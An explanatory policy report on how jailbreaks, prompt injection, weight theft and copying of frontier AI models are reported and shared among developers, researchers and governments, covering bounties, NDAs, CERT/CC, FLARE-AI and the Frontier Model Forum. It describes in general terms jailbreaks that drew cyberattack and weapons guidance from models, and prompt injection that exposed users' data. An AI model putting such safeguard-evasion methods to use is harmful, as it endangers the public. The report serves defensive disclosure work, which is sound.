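# Government participation in company-led sharing of vulnerabilities in frontier AI models

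## What a flaw in a frontier model is, and who needs to know about it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, add safeguards to stop people from using the models to cause serious harm, but outsiders keep finding ways around those safeguards. Since March 2025, the leading companies have had an agreement to exchange information about such flaws through their association, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The exchange is company-led, meaning AI companies set its rules and decide who belongs. Governments mostly work alongside it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test frontier models and tell the developers what they find.

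Suppose a company learns of a serious jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The company can fix the flaw quietly, tell its rivals, tell a government, publish, or do several of these. A quiet fix protects only the company's own product, while publication warns everyone, including attackers. Telling a rival or a government spreads the information less widely than publication, but the company has to consider what the recipient will do with it. A rival might use it in a sales pitch, and a government might restrict the model, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

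### Four examples of a model vulnerability

A model vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards that lets someone misuse, manipulate or steal it. The term covers quite different events.

One is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could adapt them to its own ends. A thief should also be able to get around the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, describes how basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals from these models, whose developers give the weights away, and how users can switch off any monitoring. Theft is the example closest to ordinary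 cybersecurity, since the weak point may well be a server or an employee's account.

Another case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading web pages or handling email. Researchers at the security company Tenable found several vulnerabilities in ChatGPT that could have let an attacker extract private information from a user's chat history and stored memories, in some cases after the user had only asked a question.

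When someone jailbreaks a model to carry out cyberattacks, the attacker is the user. UK AISI tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026. SC Media reported that its testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours, and had extended it to multi-step malicious work after about two days. This kind of misuse is hard to guard against because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it wants security staff to scan their own code with Fable 5, but that the same scan could be the start of an attack if an attacker ran it.

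A jailbreak for biological weapons works the same way, but companies have put more effort into stopping it, and fewer people have an innocent reason to ask such questions. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that worked on one model, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the other, which required a new technique. Both jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked across a whole class of harmful requests, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to then. It cautions that getting an answer out of a model does not establish that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

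Other sources define flaws differently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, calls for a disclosure process that covers algorithmic flaws in general, not only security flaws. The companies' own scheme, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, classes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities but attempts at unauthorised access as "threats". It separately lists dangerous capabilities, which a model can have even when every safeguard works.

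A flaw in a frontier model is different from an AI-discovered software vulnerability, which is a flaw in ordinary software that an AI model has found. AI models are finding these vulnerabilities in large numbers. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI tools expose flaws that had gone unnoticed. The software's maintainers must fix such a flaw, whichever model found it.

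The two kinds can occur together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the case behind the June 2026 restrictions, in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was responsible for fixing the jailbreak, since the vulnerabilities were in other code and repairing them all would not have fixed it.

### How the software industry handles flaws

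Software companies and security researchers spent decades working out what to do with this sort of knowledge. Vaibhav Garg and colleagues, writing for Aspen Digital, say that before the two groups had rules, researchers sometimes published flaws at once, vendors sometimes denied them outright, and users suffered the consequences. Vendors often treated the researchers as attackers.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure replaced this. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, then keeps quiet for a limited period, called the embargo, while the maker prepares a fix. Because the embargo ends, the maker cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Once the fix is out, the finder or a coordinator publishes an account of the flaw, so that users know to install the fix and other makers can check their own products. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* summarizes the process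 as a person who keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. It takes reports, finds the affected vendors and publishes notes. According to SEI's *The CERT Division*, it began as a small group that responded to computer incidents and grew into a research organisation of more than 200 people. Similar teams formed elsewhere, and together they set up an international forum, FIRST. Their practices later became a formal standard, ISO/IEC 29147.

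Companies also exchange warnings by sector through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where banks or electricity companies, for example, tell one another about the attacks they are seeing. A bipartisan group of US senators has suggested that AI might need one too.

CERT/CC has already put jailbreaks through its process. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a note on two techniques, one of which worked on eight AI services and the other on seven, with almost identical wording each time. It had told most of the vendors on 6 March, seven weeks before publication, but told X only on 8 April. According to the note, "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services, but its vendor-by-vendor entries contain only one statement, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which considered the matter a traditional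 jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. The process can therefore handle a jailbreak report, but it is less clear whether the companies that receive such reports think jailbreaks belong in it.

### Where models differ from software

One technique can work on AI models that rival companies built separately. When ordinary software products share a flaw, it is usually because they contain the same component. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that a person who finds a flaw in one model does not check whether every other vendor has the same weakness, and often reports it only to that model's vendor.

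This matters more because attackers can switch between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These sums depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit and are not market prices, but that probably doesn't account for a gap of more than a hundredfold. If Anthropic fixes a jailbreak and tells nobody, it protects itself, but someone whom Fable 5 refuses can still try Grok, so the public is about as safe as the weakest model available.

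Fixing a model also differs from fixing software, where a patch changes the faulty lines of code. A company usually cannot identify such lines in a model, so it often works on the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks harmful. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces a reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. One advantage over software is that a company hosting its own model can apply the new classifier for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install anything. A company cannot do this with open weights, because the model is running on other people's machines.

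*Securing AI*, an older CSET study, anticipated much of this. It predicted that patches for machine-learning systems would fix vulnerabilities only partly and would noticeably reduce performance. Its prediction that attacks on these systems would serve more as warnings than as practical threats has held up poorly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks.

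Developers doubt that these flaws can be fully eliminated. Anthropic thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Defences do improve, and OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust. But an embargo depends on a fix eventually making publication safe, and for a jailbreak that may never fully happen. A published technique can still help an attacker who varies it or uses it on a model whose developer has not defended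 against it.

### What a government can do, and what each side gains

"Telling the government" can mean several things, because a government can play five distinct roles.

- It can be a recipient of reports. After the June restrictions, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share the new safeguards so that they can test them.
- It can be a source of intelligence. Spy agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal weights, and a company has few ways to find that out for itself. Some of what they know is too sensitive to pass on, since it would expose how they learned it.
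- It can be a tester. OpenAI has had UK AISI attacking its biological safeguards since May 2025, as a continuing arrangement and not just before launches. US government testers can also draw on classified data about weapons, which a company cannot easily replace.
- It can host a hub. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse, a body that takes in vulnerability reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who must act. CERT/CC shows a halfway form: a university runs it, and its 2025 jailbreak note had the sponsorship of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency.
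- It can be an enforcer. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the White House also held GPT-5.6 Sol back from general release for twelve days, and two members of the House have proposed letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous model's shutdown.

What a company gains from sharing depends on the flaw. A government's intelligence is probably the most useful help against weight theft. For a biological jailbreak, the most useful help is more likely to come from government testers, who can judge whether the model's answer would help someone build a weapon. For hidden instructions in a web page, the company may gain more from its rivals, who run similar agents and see similar attacks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that developers who learn of one another's risks can revise their safety thresholds and emergency plans.

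Sharing gives governments information about model flaws that they would otherwise mostly lack. CSET observes that the US government was directly involved in funding and developing earlier emerging technologies, whereas private companies hold critical information about frontier AI. An agency that receives reports from several companies can notice when one technique works on all their models. It can also warn hospitals or power companies, which no AI developer is well placed to do.

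The problem is that the official who receives a report and the official who restricts a model work for the same state. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit. The FMF represents the companies, so this argument is expected from it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are sharply critical of the companies, also argue that developers have a reason not to answer jailbreak reports, because acknowledging one creates a record that could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. And the June restrictions did come after the government learned of a jailbreak report.

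Government pressure can also make vulnerability reporting more open. After the restrictions, Anthropic set up a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. Reporters don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and are free to tell other affected companies. Anthropic's programme for biological and other weapons jailbreaks stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

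## How reports of flaws reach the companies

An outside researcher who wants to report a jailbreak in a company's model must first find a reporting channel and qualify to use it. The company may then ask the researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and it decides how serious the flaw is. Its terms also govern who else, including governments, may learn of the jailbreak.

### Finding a channel

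Software companies take reports from outsiders in two main ways. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports without paying for them, and usually includes a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, known as a safe harbour. A bug bounty also pays researchers for their reports.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, covers 264 AI companies. The researchers took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for disclosure policies. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and only 18% mentioned AI-related flaws.

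The 36% figure is a poor guide to frontier developers because the sample included many sellers of data science tools, most of which had no channel. Only 8% of model providers had none. Someone reporting a jailbreak is more likely to find a channel that doesn't accept jailbreaks than no channel at all. Piao and colleagues found that, among policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90% accepted model extraction (copying a model by querying it), 71% accepted prompt injection, and only 27% accepted jailbreaks. Companies seem most willing to accept AI flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, but most of the real-world AI incidents in the study involved harmful content.

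Exclusion can also leave a researcher without legal protection. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's usage rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour may not cover flaws that the programme excludes.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three let reporters stay anonymous and nine allowed public disclosure. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, though the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. The team also spoke to AI researchers, many of whom did not know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

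### What the leading developers accept

OpenAI splits reports among several programmes. One bounty covers ordinary security bugs and now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In March, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injection, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are outside its scope and go to private programmes on particular harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its programme for biological jailbreaks permanent. A researcher who finds a cyber jailbreak seems to have no standing programme to send it to, unless OpenAI makes an exception or runs a private campaign.

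Anthropic also pays for biological jailbreaks, under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Those terms cover only jailbreaks that get the model to answer a set of biological questions, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is separate and runs on the bounty platform HackerOne.

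| Channel | Jailbreaks it takes | Who may report | Reward | Agreement to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber, Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | None |
| Anthropic, email address | Any | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
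| Google, product feedback | Individual bad answers | Any user | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Any "model issues" | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | – | – | – |

The rules of Anthropic's general bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but invite people to send them to the email address in Anthropic's row. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. The address weakens that claim a little, but it doesn't guarantee a reply. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), one researcher has complained that Anthropic didn't answer emails about a jailbreak that still worked. This is one person's account, but the researcher is better connected than most and had described several ways around the company's safeguards in July, together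 with staff of the Software Engineering Institute.

Longpre and colleagues found that Google's policy limits its bounty for AI products to three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of content violations elsewhere. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the alternatives Google offers, a thumbs-down button beside an answer and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method or promised a response.

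By the same account, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

### Who grades the report, and who may hear of it

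The company that built the model usually judges how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, using an internal rubric and what its terms call "our sole criteria and discretion". Some discretion is hard to avoid, since someone with the right expertise has to check whether the biology is correct. But developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as less serious. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute the severity and set the timetable for fixes themselves. A common scale might narrow these disputes, and Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released a first version for cyber jailbreaks.

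The two Anthropic channels differ most in what happens after a report is graded. Participants in the biological programme may say publicly that it exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Someone who reports a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 may publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing.

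OpenAI's terms resemble the stricter of these. The NDA for its GPT-5.5 round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. The permanent programme that replaced that round also requires an NDA.

Neither company's published terms for biological jailbreaks make an exception for government officials. A participant who finds a technique that gets biological weapons advice out of both companies' models cannot tell UK AISI or CAISI without permission, and it is unclear whether they may tell the second company. The agreements participants sign could be looser than the published summaries, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have dealt with these programmes as researchers, say the NDAs prevent disclosure to governments indefinitely.

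The restriction binds only the researcher. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, so it can pass a finding to officials whenever it likes. Governments therefore learn of these jailbreaks if the company decides to tell them, or if their own testers find them independently. They can't learn from testing how many reports a company has received or how long it took to act on them.

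### The argument over secrecy

Companies have good reason to want jailbreaks kept confidential until they are fixed, because the details of a working jailbreak are instructions for using it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. One of its four factors is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on this factor, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even if the model hasn't changed.

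The case for secrecy is even stronger for reports about biological weapons, because the evidence may include the dangerous answers themselves. Fixes for jailbreaks are also often partial, so a method that the company counts as resolved may still be dangerous. This is probably the best defence of Anthropic's rule that even resolved jailbreaks stay confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should not publish working attacks on unfixed models. They want the NDAs to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also allow researchers to notify governments and other developers whose models are affected.

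The critics have the stronger argument about notifying governments. A confidential report to a government testing body hardly makes a jailbreak easier for attackers to find, so the danger of publication can't justify withholding the report. A company might still worry about what the government would do with it, but the secrecy isn't meant to address that worry. Publication is a harder question, because a deadline could expire while the jailbreak still works somewhere.

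Strict terms can also cause the leaks they are meant to prevent. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of accepting the terms, so the companies get no warning. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, Hacker News users complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic has warned that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

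Some evaluators set their own terms for disclosure. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research organisation Transluce treats universal jailbreaks much like security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them, but stays free to publish its research. This arrangement is close to the embargo in software disclosure and gives the company no permanent veto. Setting such terms is easier for an organisation that evaluates models independently than for someone who wants a bounty.

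### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that disorganisation does not explain every unanswered report. If acknowledging a jailbreak creates a record that a plaintiff could use, the threat of a negligence suit gives companies a reason not to accept reports, even though it ought to make them careful.

The evidence that fear of liability leads companies to ignore jailbreak reports is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear can deter developers from documenting the risks of their models. They add that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. These facts show that developers think about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak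 report because of it. SpaceXAI's automated reply is consistent with fear of liability, but it could equally mean that nobody reads the inbox.

Fear of liability may not explain much on its own. Staying silent does little to protect a company, because the sender keeps a copy of the email and a plaintiff could argue that the company ignored a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic also face lawsuits, yet they pay people to send them jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could answer, correctly, that the NDAs keep those reports out of public view, but NDAs don't explain the open cyber channel as easily. Fear of lawsuits may well be one reason among several. Its importance matters to governments because a law that shields companies from liability will bring in more reports only if fear of liability was keeping them out.

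### FLARE-AI

Even for a researcher who has signed no agreement, reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can be slow. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for a separate report to each affected organisation. Filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

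FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source tool that its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It follows a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) for standard reports and a central body to route them. The developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and CISA.

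The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form ends the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and about 30 fields. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the model concerned. The reporter then chooses among them or downloads the file. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

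One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which takes reports through VINCE, its platform for handling vulnerability cases. Its staff review the report with the Software Engineering Institute's AI incident team. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their own products. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. A researcher can therefore leave it to CERT/CC to find out who else has the same flaw.

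FLARE-AI depends on organisations agreeing to receive its reports, and at launch only a few had agreed. Zhu and colleagues were still building the connections to the rest. Advising on the form did not commit a developer to answering reports sent through it. The tool also cannot release anyone from an NDA, so a researcher who has already submitted a jailbreak to one of the biological bounties would still need the company's consent to send it to CERT/CC.

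Wider distribution increases the risk that a working jailbreak will leak. Whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes is still unknown, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. They designed the tool for coordination, so it doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, but its intended recipients include CISA. Once the routing works, a researcher who has not signed an NDA could notify the developer and the US government with the same form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard the tool as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks.

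## How companies exchange flaws through the Frontier Model Forum

A company that receives a jailbreak report can warn its competitors through the FMF, a non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies, but no governments, have signed an agreement that lets them confidentially exchange information about flaws in their models.

### How the agreement came about

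The original plans for such an exchange included governments. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to work towards sharing information "among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF that same month, with a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

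The agreement followed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had spent the previous year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could share and what legal protection they would need. It had also tried the idea on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen. That information was meant for publication anyway, but the agreement also covers information a company would want to keep from the public, such as a jailbreak that still works.

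Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee that the agreement is voluntary (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A member that finds a serious jailbreak therefore seems free not to share it.

### What members can share

The agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the data from which a model learns.

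Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. If a company caught a foreign group trying to access its model's weights, it could send the other members the IP addresses the group had used, so they could check their own systems for activity from the same addresses.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company might discover that its new model can help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Its competitors would want to know, because their next models may well be able to do the same.

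The Frontier Model Forum deliberately keeps the exchange focused on serious risks to national security and public safety, particularly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argues that this narrow scope brings together the people who are building defences against those risks and gives them information they can use. The drawback is that a jailbreak that only makes a model write abusive messages probably falls outside the exchange.

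### What a member may do with a competitor's jailbreak

Suppose Anthropic sends the other members a jailbreak that gets advice on biological weapons out of Claude. OpenAI can try the jailbreak on its own models. If it works there, OpenAI can use it to strengthen its classifiers and to generate training examples that teach its models to refuse. OpenAI can also add the jailbreak to the tests for future models and watch for users who try it.

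All of these fall within the nine permitted uses that the FMF set out in May 2026, which also include safety research and planning for incidents. Each use must serve safety or security, so OpenAI's sales staff may not tell customers that Claude failed, and its researchers may not use the material simply to make a model more capable.

These limits also help with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another. People who meet to discuss flaws in unreleased models could easily start discussing launch dates. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum's legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The update doesn't explain how they do this, whether a member can send a jailbreak to only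 some competitors, or who would notice if a recipient misused it.

The nine uses do not include passing the information to a government. The closest use is safety research, which includes enabling independent evaluations. If Google learns from Anthropic about a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, Google can presumably tell CAISI that Gemini has a flaw, but it is unclear whether Google may hand over what Anthropic sent. The full agreement may have an exception that the FMF's summary leaves out. Anthropic could still tell CAISI about the jailbreak directly.

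### What the members have exchanged

The FMF reported in February 2026 that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, questions that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask. For instance, someone who asks how a virus spreads between mammals may be working on a vaccine. A company has to decide how much its model should tell that person, and a shared dataset lets it test the model on many such questions.

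Three months later, the FMF said that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This may well be true, but the FMF gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the members have exchanged or whether all six contribute. There is also no figure for how long a jailbreak keeps working against the other members' models after one member reports it.

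CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks is more informative, because it says when CERT/CC contacted the vendors. The FMF has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but a yearly total would hardly help an attacker. Meserole argues that a sharing channel should favour useful information over volume, which counts against relying on totals alone. One universal jailbreak can matter more than hundreds of minor variations. A common severity scale, such as the one the FMF has begun to develop, would make the totals more meaningful, as would reporting how long each member took to fix each flaw.

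Outside tests don't settle whether the exchange works either. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok was far easier to jailbreak than the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, is not an FMF member. The gap could exist because members benefit from one another's warnings, or because Anthropic and OpenAI put more work into their own defences.

### Where governments stand

When the agreement began, the FMF said that only member firms could take part "at this stage". In its February 2026 update, it said that it would first try sharing outside its membership with other frontier AI companies. Starting with them is reasonable because attackers can switch to a non-member's model. The FMF also planned further channels among industry, governments and others, but only "as needed". In May, it said that it was working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

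No such channel seems to have opened since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, showed no announcement of one up to 10 September 2026. Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes commitments to internal controls, independent audits, board oversight and regular meetings on standards, but mentions no arrangement for telling the government about model flaws. The accord's membership also differs from the FMF's, since SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it and Amazon and Microsoft did not.

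Meserole's testimony of 4 June 2026 contains a case for leaving things roughly as they are. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He did not mention Executive Order 14409, which had called for a new clearinghouse two days earlier. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised not to advocate specific measures, but the existing channels suit the companies, which decide what to send through them.

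Separate channels work well enough for a flaw in one company's model, but less well for a technique that affects several companies. CAISI would need to hear about such a technique from more than one developer and notice the match, even though the developers might already have compared their results through the FMF. The channels Meserole described also lead only to the US government, while the 2023 mandate referred to governments in general.

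Letting an agency into the exchange itself could create problems. Meserole wants the government to make clear when it might have to publish information that companies volunteer. A company that feared restrictions like those of June 2026 might also stop reporting flaws in its own models, or become too eager to report flaws in a competitor's.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the FMF complains that people confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. A single jailbreak could involve all three. A company that finds the jailbreak in testing and warns its competitors is sharing information. If an attacker later uses it against a hospital, the company may have to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Incident response is stopping the attacker and repairing the damage.

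| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The developer's own teams and those affected, sometimes with government agencies |
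| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and recovery |

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) exchange is only for sharing information. The FMF said at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". But its definition of information sharing includes sharing with governments, such as when a developer informally briefs an agency on what it found by attacking its own model. The distinction between sharing and reporting therefore doesn't require governments to be absent from the exchange. They are absent because the members began by sharing among themselves.

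The distinction matters most for jailbreaks that nobody is known to have used in an attack. The FMF thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and early warnings better than compulsory reporting does. It also does not want participation in an exchange to trigger a duty to report. Both positions are sensible up to a point, because an agency that received every minor jailbreak would struggle to pick out the dangerous ones, and companies would tell one another less if the recipient had to file a report on each message.

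Many of the jailbreaks researchers report have not yet been used in an attack, because researchers try to find them before attackers do. If companies share these jailbreaks only voluntarily, and only with one another, officials may never hear of them.

### Copying of models by Chinese competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment.

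The copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They object when outsiders do it without permission, which they call adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, describes several methods. A copier may ask the teacher to reason through hard scientific problems, then collect the questions, reasoning and answers as training data. It may also have the teacher grade other models' work and explain its criteria. Ordinary users make similar requests, so copying is hard to detect. A company is more likely to detect it if competitors share which accounts they have caught.

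This fits the 2025 agreement fairly well. Defense One (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as saying the copiers use "tens of thousands of proxies and jailbreaking techniques". Jailbreaks are vulnerabilities under the agreement, and a network of fraudulent accounts is plausibly a threat.

Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the student's developer then releases the weights, anyone can use those abilities unmonitored. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure American critical infrastructure will be ineffective unless the country also deals with adversarial distillation. That goes too far, since a hospital that fixes its software is better protected whichever model an attacker uses. But a company that has spent months making a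 model refuse requests for cyberattacks would understandably worry about a copy that doesn't refuse them.

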